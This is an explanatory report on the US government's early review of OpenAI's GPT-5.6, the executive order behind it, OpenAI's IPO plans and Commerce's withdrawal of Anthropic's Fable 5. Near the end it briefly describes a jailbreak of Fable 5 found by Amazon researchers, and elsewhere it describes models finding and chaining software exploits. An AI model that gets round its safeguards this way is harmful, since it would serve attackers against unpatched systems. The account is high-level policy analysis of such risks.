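# OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 for US government review, and its plans to go public

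## What happened between 2 June and 9 July 2026

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its GPT-5.6 family of AI models in two stages. At the US government's request, it first released them only to a small group of partner organisations, on 26 June 2026. It released them to everyone on 9 July. In the same weeks, OpenAI was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and the press reported that it might delay the IPO until 2027.

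On the evening of Thursday 25 June, the technology news site SiliconANGLE published *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026), which covered two stories from that day and relied mostly on other outlets' reporting. Reuters and the subscription news site The Information had reported that OpenAI would give its next model to selected partners before the public, at the Trump administration's request. The New York Times had reported that the company was leaning towards a stock market listing in 2027 instead of late 2026. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese group that has invested in OpenAI, and in Kioxia, which makes memory chips for AI servers, fell on the news. Neither OpenAI nor the White House had yet commented in public.

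The table sets out the main events, with the kind of evidence behind each.

| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework for early government access to advanced AI models | Official text |
| 8 June | OpenAI discloses that it has submitted a confidential draft of its IPO paperwork | OpenAI's statement |
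| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from two models of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Anthropic withdraws them | Anthropic's statement |
| 24 June | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells staff that GPT-5.6 will go to a few partners first | Unnamed people |
| 25 June | Altman repeats this in a memo; the press reports the government's request and the possible delay to the listing | Leaked memo, unnamed people |
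| 26 June | The limited preview of GPT-5.6 begins | OpenAI's statement |
| 7 July, late evening | OpenAI announces a wide release for 9 July | OpenAI's statement |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | OpenAI's statement |

### The request and the limited preview

The order of 2 June deals with frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at the time they are developed. Its official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show such models to the government early. GPT-5.6 was ready in June, so OpenAI and the government had no agreed procedure and settled the terms of this release between themselves.

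Ten days after the order, the US government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company disabled both models for all its customers to comply. Those models were already in use, whereas the government intervened before GPT-5.6 launched. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as a first for an American AI company.

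Altman told OpenAI's staff about the limited release before the public knew of it, at a question-and-answer session on Wednesday 24 June. He said that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for that, and that this was the best way to get the model widely released soon. The Information reported his remarks, citing people familiar with the matter, and quoted a memo he sent to staff the next day. Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

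Axios, citing one unnamed source, reported that the request came from two White House offices that advise the President: the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, Reuters named the same two offices, which lends the claim some support, though both outlets may have spoken to the same person. Axios also reported that Altman had discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the day of the staff session. Its source said OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

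On Friday 26 June, OpenAI announced the limited preview in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and confirmed that the government had requested it. OpenAI had already shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and had told them which organisations, which it called "trusted partners", were getting the model before the general public. It did not publish the partners' names or number, or identify the officials behind the request. It said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

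According to the leaked memo, the government approves customers, but according to the published statement, OpenAI only tells the government who is taking part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave both versions, saying that the first users had government approval and that the process consisted of OpenAI sharing names and the government giving feedback. The list was to grow the following week. It is unclear from these accounts whether officials ever turned a customer down.

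The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models and works with their developers on standards, tested GPT-5.6 for the government, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Both details come from an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, which reported on Tuesday 7 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Late that night OpenAI announced on X that the launch would follow on Thursday. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) noted that the government had eased its restrictions on Anthropic's two models the week before.

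A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing rested with the companies. However, Fortune (2026) reported on 9 July that OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leadership. The two parties themselves disagree on this point, so better access to unnamed sources would not resolve it.

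OpenAI went ahead with the wide release on 9 July, after a limited preview of 13 days, close to what the memo had led staff to expect. Altman told CNBC that day that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had had a "collaborative back and forth" with senior officials, including Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" afterwards, in remarks that Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* also carried.

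### Sol, Terra and Luna

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions. Sol is the flagship, Terra is a mid-range model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. In OpenAI's naming scheme, the number marks the generation and the name marks the tier, which lets the company update one tier without changing the others.

Developers who build on the models pay by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of one. OpenAI charges a higher rate for tokens the model writes than for tokens the customer sends.

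| Model | Price per million tokens at launch (input / output) | Price from 30 July (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

At launch, a job with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output cost $8 on Sol, $4 on Terra and $1.60 on Luna. Prices stayed the same from the preview to the wide release. Three weeks after the wide release, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts that make the June coverage's figures for Terra and Luna out of date.

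OpenAI says Terra roughly matches its previous model, GPT-5.5, at half the price. Sol was at or near the top of the field that summer. The release announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that it scored 58.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and science, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Some early testers quoted by Axios found Fable more intelligent but GPT-5.6 more reliable for regular tasks. Sol also has an "ultra" setting, which by default uses four AI agents to work on parts of a task in parallel.

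Washington was concerned about the improvement in hacking. The ExploitBench benchmark measures how far a model can get in attacking flawed software, from reaching the vulnerable code to running code of the attacker's choice. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 73.5%. GPT-5.5 had scored 47.9%, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic chose in April to share only with selected partners, had scored 74.2%. The source who spoke to Axios in June said the government had intervened because of "Mythos-like" capability.

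During the limited preview, the partners could use the models only through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the API, which connects other companies' software to the models. Ordinary ChatGPT users had no access. From 9 July, paying subscribers could use Sol in ChatGPT. Free users could use Terra, but only in Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks that OpenAI launched the same day. The rollout was worldwide and took about 24 hours.

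### The steps of a listing, and which of them could slip

OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), a notice of a few sentences dated 8 June, disclosed the company's stock market plans more than two weeks before the reports of 25 June. It said that OpenAI had "recently" submitted a confidential draft S-1, the registration statement that a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI said it was announcing the submission because it expected the news to leak. It had not decided on timing, and said "it may be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company, but the draft gave it the option of going public sooner.

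The notice came in a crowded month. Anthropic had filed for an IPO on 1 June, and the rocket company SpaceX, which also develops AI, was due to start trading on 12 June, as the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026) pointed out. SpaceX had therefore nearly finished a process that the other two had just begun. For a company that takes the confidential route, the process runs in this order:

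1. The company submits a draft S-1 to the SEC in confidence. The draft describes its business, its finances and the risks to investors. Smaller companies already had this option when the SEC opened it to all issuers in July 2017.
2. SEC staff send written comments, and the company answers them and revises the draft, often more than once.
3. The company files the S-1 publicly, together with the earlier drafts. Investors and journalists can now read it.
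4. Executives and their banks hold a roadshow, a series of presentations to large investors, and gauge how many shares those investors would buy and at what price.
5. The SEC declares the registration effective, and the company and its banks set the price. SpaceX did this on 11 June, at $135 a share, and raised $75 billion.
6. The shares begin trading on an exchange, usually the next day. For SpaceX that was the Nasdaq.

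OpenAI controls much of the pace, but at least 15 days must pass between its public filing and the start of the roadshow under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the SEC kept this interval when it widened the confidential process in March 2025. The rule still applied in the summer of 2026, though panellists at an SEC event in July urged the regulator to shorten or abolish the wait, according to Lynn (2026) in *SEC Holds Roundtable on Modernizing IPOs and Expanding Access to Public Markets*. To open a roadshow on 8 September, for example, OpenAI would have had to publish its S-1 by 24 August.

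Outsiders see very little before that publication. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the SEC releases its correspondence with a company no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements* explains that the drafts and letters can stay private if the company drops the offering. A company can therefore complete the first two steps and then stop without showing investors its accounts.

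SiliconANGLE wrote on 25 June that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027 "rather than filing this year", but OpenAI had announced its confidential draft 17 days earlier. The wording is technically defensible, because in the SEC's vocabulary a company "submits" a draft and "files" only the public version, but most readers would have concluded that OpenAI had not started. The possible delay affected only the public S-1 and the steps after it. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* correctly describes the draft documents as already at the SEC and the listing as in doubt.

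SiliconANGLE also attributes the news of a delay inconsistently, first to Altman's staff session of 24 June and later to The New York Times. The Times is the safer attribution. According to Quartz's summary of the Times report (Quartz, 2026), unnamed sources said that the company's advisers offered Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner at a lower one, and that he refused to go below $1 trillion. Quartz puts OpenAI's most recent private valuation at $730 billion, while SiliconANGLE puts it at $852 billion. The difference equals the $122 billion that investors put in during that round, so the two figures are presumably the company's value before and after the investment.

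OpenAI itself had said little about the listing. It had confirmed that it had filed a draft and had not set a date, and an unnamed spokesperson had earlier told Reuters that an IPO was "not our focus". In *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, the Bloomberg journalists Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) reported the role of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The autumn target, the trillion-dollar floor and the lean towards 2027 all came from unnamed sources. In *OpenAI*, an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) also separates what the company confirmed from what unnamed sources said, but still treats the reported delay as likely, because several outlets had corroborated it and the finance chief's preference for 2027 had been in print since October 2025. When Rolfes published on 13 July, four days after the wide release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's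 S-1 was still confidential and the company had not committed to a date.

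## Why the White House asked and why OpenAI agreed

The White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 because the model was good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Officials had worried about that ability since April, when Anthropic announced a model that had it. By June the President had signed an order on the subject, but the agencies had not yet worked out how to apply it. OpenAI agreed to the request because it thought doing so was the quickest way to get the model to the public, though it said openly that it disliked the terms.

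### The case for letting defenders go first

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control. An exploit is a program or technique that makes use of one. When someone finds a vulnerability, the developer has to write a patch, and the administrators of every affected system then have to install it without interrupting users' work. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, points out that AI has so far sped up finding vulnerabilities more than writing patches. If a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities goes on sale to everyone at once, attackers can use it to find new ones while most systems are still unpatched.

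Limited early access is a way to avoid this. Software makers, banks and utilities get the model some weeks before the public, look for the flaws an attacker would find, and fix the worst. The Lawfare article compares this head start to what some researchers call an adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its spread. The argument holds only if the organisations with early access are the ones that can do the patching and attackers do not already have a comparable tool.

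Michael Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the two White House offices behind the request to OpenAI. He made the case in May in a Milken Institute interview, *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026). Kratsios called the new models an opportunity to "build the strongest cyber fortress in the world" by using them to find and patch vulnerabilities in critical systems before adversaries could get in. He also wanted the government to be able to test models itself. He said the present concern was hacking, but later models might be good at things related to biological or nuclear threats.

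Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, heads the other office. At a conference in September, he put more emphasis on keeping the technology away from adversaries. He said the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. He added that AI had exposed weaknesses that organisations had neglected for decades, rather than creating new problems. This suggests that a few weeks' notice would most help organisations that were ready to act on it.

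### What Mythos Preview changed

Until April 2026 much of this was hypothetical. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three that developers had since patched:

- In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that often runs firewalls, a 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it.
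- In FFmpeg, a video component inside a great many other programs, a 16-year-old flaw sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing it.
- In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that took an ordinary user to complete control of the machine.

Mythos Preview found nearly all of its vulnerabilities without human guidance. Anthropic expected other developers, including some who might be less careful, to reach the same level before long. It later found, in research it shared with Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter, that the model could turn a newly disclosed vulnerability into a working exploit in hours, a task that had taken weeks. An organisation that takes a month to install a patch is therefore exposed for most of that month.

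Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and by 2 June it had added about 150 more organisations. This limited release was much like OpenAI's in June, except that Anthropic made the decision itself, chose partners for the defensive work they could do, and named the most prominent ones.

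The announcement alarmed the Treasury in particular. Citing people familiar with the talks, Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that financial institutions had warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the systems banks use to send each other money. One of these, the Federal Reserve's Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not take over all of that traffic. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos.

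Bessent also thought that the White House was responding too slowly. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, cite unnamed officials who described friction between him and Cairncross over who was responsible for what. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, opposed the resulting order but accepted part of the concern. He complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "got everyone really worried", but conceded that there was "some truth to it", according to an Associated Press report published by WCCB Charlotte as *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

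### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own defences and help for other defenders. Section 2, for example, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Section 3, which has three clauses, deals with models that companies have yet to release. It puts the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and Homeland Security in charge. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

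**Clause (a)** requires the agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including Cairncross and Kratsios. Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of learning how close its model came to the threshold. Only hacking ability counts, so a model would not qualify because of worrying skills in biology, despite what Kratsios had said in May.

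Under **clause (b)**, developers in the voluntary framework may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, whose early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

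Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, although press reports such as *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) often described them as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer could follow the procedure exactly and still release the model to the public well after the thirtieth day.

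Clause (c) bars reading Section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had raised the prospect of something close to this on 6 May. He said that future models should go through a process and be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, but Section 3 gives nobody that power over a model. Clause (c) applies only to Section 3, however, and Section 5 leaves every department's existing legal powers unchanged.

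The White House stressed that the process was narrow, saying on the day of the signing that it was not "conducting oversight of all new models", which it said would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that the order was a step in the right direction but vague about how the NSA's director would decide which models qualified and how the government would choose the partners that got early access. The choice of partners became OpenAI's main complaint three weeks later.

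### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on Thursday 21 May, with the heads of AI companies in the Oval Office. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. According to the fullest account, *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks called Trump that morning without other officials' knowledge. He reportedly passed on the fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing regime and slow American companies down. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the draft, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

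The objections centred on the length of the review. The leaked draft, as quoted in PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), allowed the government access for "up to 90 days" before release to trusted partners. SiliconANGLE's report of 22 May (2026) changed this maximum to a minimum, describing a review "at least 90 days" before release. Even a maximum of 90 days was long for this industry. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accepted that a company taking part would ship later than one that stayed out. They also noted that developers had recently released six models in three months, and doubted whether CAISI had the staff to review so many at once.

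Trump signed the revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. It cut the maximum to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14, according to a comparison of the two texts by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The other notable change added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead departments must consult. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, judged that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger dispute over it, since the rest was much the same.

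Unlike Sacks, OpenAI had supported the May draft, according to reports relayed by SiliconANGLE and PPC Land. On 2 June it called the signed order an important step, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". OpenAI had therefore endorsed the idea of early government access, and an order that provided for joint selection of partners, before anyone asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

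### A model ready before the procedure

When OpenAI announced its preview, the agencies had 36 days left to finish the benchmark and the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company described this as an in-between period, in which the government had said it would evaluate new models but had not said how. The two sides ended up with a process that resembled the order's procedure but lacked most of its formal parts.

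| Stage | Under Section 3 of the order | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a model needs review | Classified benchmark and a determination by the NSA's director | No public designation; an unnamed source cited "Mythos-like" capability |
| Early government access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | About a month of previews and meetings before 26 June |
| Choosing trusted partners | Developer and government together | OpenAI proposed a list and the White House removed some names |
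| Wide release | No date or condition | 13 days after the preview began |

The biggest departure, shown in the first row, is the use of "Mythos-like" in place of a threshold. With a threshold, OpenAI could have known in advance, at least in principle, whether the government wanted to see its model. "Mythos-like" is a comparison with a competitor's product that doesn't specify how close the resemblance has to be. OpenAI had encouraged the comparison by reporting that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark. It had also concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, but neither the company's threshold nor the government's unfinished one determined what should happen next.

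It was also unclear whose agreement OpenAI needed. Cairncross and Kratsios, whose offices made the request, have only a consulting role under Section 3, as does Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick called Altman on 24 June, after OpenAI had shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials. He warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies agreed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relies on The Information. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model.

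Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted this kind of arrangement on 26 May, when the order seemed to have been abandoned. They argued that without a settled procedure, the government would still get early access, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. Trump signed the order a week later, but their description still fit GPT-5.6 because there was still no working framework and the terms had to be negotiated.

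### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI called the limited preview a "short-term step" and said "we believe it is the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Altman had told his staff much the same. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* summarises a Politico report of 25 June that OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict the model. Axios gives a slightly different account, in which OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect a limit of about 20 partners or government approval of each one. In both accounts the preview was slower than the launch OpenAI wanted, so it could be the fastest route to broad availability only when compared with a launch the government opposed or with waiting for the framework.

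Waiting would have delayed the launch by at least five weeks, and longer if the government had then used its full 30 days. Launching over the government's objection risked a directive after release, like the one Anthropic had just received. The Decoder, citing The Information, writes that officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them of its plan to release Fable 5, but the Commerce Department issued its directive three days after the launch. OpenAI has not publicly given this as a reason, but Anthropic's experience would have given it good cause to want explicit support before a wide release. OpenAI told Axios that the government knew about and supported its plan to launch broadly very soon, unless the additional testing turned up concerns.

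In its June announcement, OpenAI gave another explanation for the limited release. It wrote that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that this uncertainty, together with the jump in Sol's abilities, was why it was pairing the model with stronger safeguards and "a phased release". Read alone, that passage presents the limited preview as the company's own precaution rather than a response to the government's request. OpenAI may well have seen some benefit in a trial period, but reports that it had planned a broader launch suggest that the government's request was the deciding factor.

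OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent because it would keep the best tools from people who needed them, including ordinary users, developers, businesses, partners abroad and cyber defenders. The defenders matter most here because the government's policy was supposed to help them. OpenAI argued that Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks, so holding it back would take more from defenders than from attackers. The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* makes a similar case without reference to a particular company. It argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable for as long as they lack the best tools, and that hostile states and criminals will keep building their own AI whatever Washington does about public access.

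Both arguments favour getting strong models to defenders quickly, so they conflict less than they seem to. The government's policy works better if a short list can cover the most important defenders, while OpenAI's works better if useful defensive work is spread across thousands of organisations that no official would think to include. Which policy fits GPT-5.6 depends a good deal on who the partners were.

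### How OpenAI and the government chose the partners

Axios and the Associated Press both reported that about 20 companies had access on the first day. Bloomberg, as cited by The Stack, also reported 20 and said they used the models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. OpenAI's documents mention only its API and Codex.

OpenAI began the selection by approaching organisations that already had an account representative at the company. There was no application form or waiting list, according to its customer help page, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. Invited organisations had to enrol and then wait, because access remained "subject to review". The API and Codex required separate approval. Companies that had tested earlier versions were not guaranteed a place.

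The page states twice that membership of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's separate programme for cybersecurity users, which includes identity checks, did not bring access to GPT-5.6 either. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for giving defenders access first, since OpenAI already had a list of people who had applied to use its models for security work. Some of them may have been among the 20 by another route. But the published criteria describe large customers with an account manager, while Anthropic had picked its Mythos partners for the software they protect.

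OpenAI then gave its list to the government. An unnamed White House official told The Washington Post that the White House approved the list but excluded a handful of entities outside the United States (*OpenAI says the U.S. government will vet users of its latest AI*). This is the clearest evidence that officials turned some customers down. OpenAI chose whom to propose and the government could say no, so *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* overstates the government's role when it says the government selected the users. The official did not explain the exclusions, though they fit the administration's concern about foreign access to such models, which was also the basis of its action against Anthropic.

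It is unclear how much the list grew after that. OpenAI expected to add companies in the week after 26 June, and when it announced the wide release it said it was already expanding the preview globally, according to PYMNTS, but it gave no numbers. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* still put the preview at about 20 partners after the government had cleared the launch. The article's statement that OpenAI had not set a date for general release was already out of date, so its partner count may have been too.

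OpenAI described the government's role in milder terms as its audience widened. Altman's memo referred to approval "customer by customer", while the public announcement mentioned only sharing the partners' participation. The help page is milder still, omitting the government's request and describing OpenAI as "working in coordination with the government". It refers to each participant's "approval" without saying who gives it.

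The Washington Post's account supports the memo. Sharing a list with someone who can remove names from it amounts to asking for approval, and the public wording, though accurate, leaves out that power. Altman was blunter in a post on X on the day of the launch, writing, "I just dont like the idea of the government picking the customers". He added that he was confident "we will get to a better place".

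### Where the two sides agreed and differed

OpenAI and the administration agreed on more than Altman's post suggests. Both thought that GPT-5.6's hacking ability justified government testing before a wide release, called the arrangement voluntary, and treated it as temporary. OpenAI said it was helping the administration develop "a repeatable process for future model releases", and a second White House official told The Washington Post that the government was working with AI companies on a long-term approach. On 9 July Altman said that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and that officials seemed to share those goals (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He expected the next model to go through much more smoothly.

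The White House and OpenAI disagreed over how customers were chosen. The White House fact sheet accompanying the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Within a month, officials were deciding which of OpenAI's customers could use its best model first. The administration could reply that the order provides for joint selection and that OpenAI had welcomed the order. Altman objected to how this worked in practice, because the government held a veto and had published no criteria for using it. The White House later denied that OpenAI had needed its permission to launch.

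They also disagreed about how a delay affects security. The administration thought a few weeks of restricted access kept a dangerous tool from adversaries while selected organisations prepared. OpenAI thought the delay left most defenders without the tool. Hospitals, banks and security firms that were not partners had to wait until 9 July, when attackers could also get GPT-5.6.

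## Whether the review was a licence in all but name

OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request and released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. No statute required it to obtain consent, and no order telling it to wait is publicly known. Refusing would still have been risky. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had turned down a similar request, and that same day the Commerce Department issued a directive that took Anthropic's two best models off the market. Critics say this amounts to a licensing system, while the White House says companies remain free to release what they like.

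### The complaint and the denial

Dean Ball briefly advised the Trump administration on AI in 2025 and has since become a frequent critic. When Trump signed the order of 2 June, Ball said that its voluntary testing programme would be compulsory in practice. On the day the limited preview began, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right, because the administration had first taken Fable 5 away from the public and had now confined GPT-5.6 to a few American companies. His main objection was that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval, and that even officials did not seem to know which safeguards would make them comfortable with the wide release of a model as capable as Mythos.

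Ball had already written, in a passage Fortune quoted in mid-June, that AI "is licensed now, but the requirements change constantly and are always a secret". In his view, this made the rules harsher for companies the administration disliked. He also thought officials made things worse by insisting that they were not regulating AI, because this gave them an excuse to write vague rules and oppose laws that would limit their power.

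Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was "repurposing existing legal authorities into what is effectively a backdoor licensing regime". He was talking about the directive against Anthropic, at least ten days before Roytburg and Nolan repeated the remark in their report on GPT-5.6. His description fits the Anthropic case better than the GPT-5.6 preview, because Commerce used a legal authority against Anthropic, while officials are not known to have cited one when they approached OpenAI.

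Both the complaint and Ball's version of it allow for government involvement. In *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball compares the new situation with drug regulation. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejects a drug, it must rely on grounds set by Congress and explain its decision in writing. The company can then appeal, first within the agency and eventually in court. Ball says he does not want an FDA for AI, but he wants officials to be bound by rules of this kind. By that standard, OpenAI was worse off than an applicant for a licence, because it waited for the government's agreement without any of an applicant's rights.

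On 8 July, a White House official told Axios that no permission was "required or granted". The official added that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary, and pointed to the June order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing. Some outside analysts had read the order in much the same way. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that the administration still had little interest in regulating the industry.

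This answer is correct about the order, but the government also had powers outside it. Commerce had acted against Anthropic under export-control law, which predates the order.

### How Anthropic lost two models and got them back

Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration well before June. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without explicit bans on their use for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which barred its models from military work, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

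A second dispute concerned who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic cut off its access when officials asked. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5.

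On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but he also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

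The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Commerce gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Politico reported that Bessent told him he was making "a bad decision" (cited in Kahn, 2026, *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived just after 5 p.m., and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

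Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. The requirement did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it cut everyone off. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls to get Fable 5 off the market altogether. This is plausible, since withdrawal was one of the two things officials had asked for that day.

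Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. The letter did not describe the security concern in detail, and the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read particular code and fix the flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models on these grounds would stop almost every new release.

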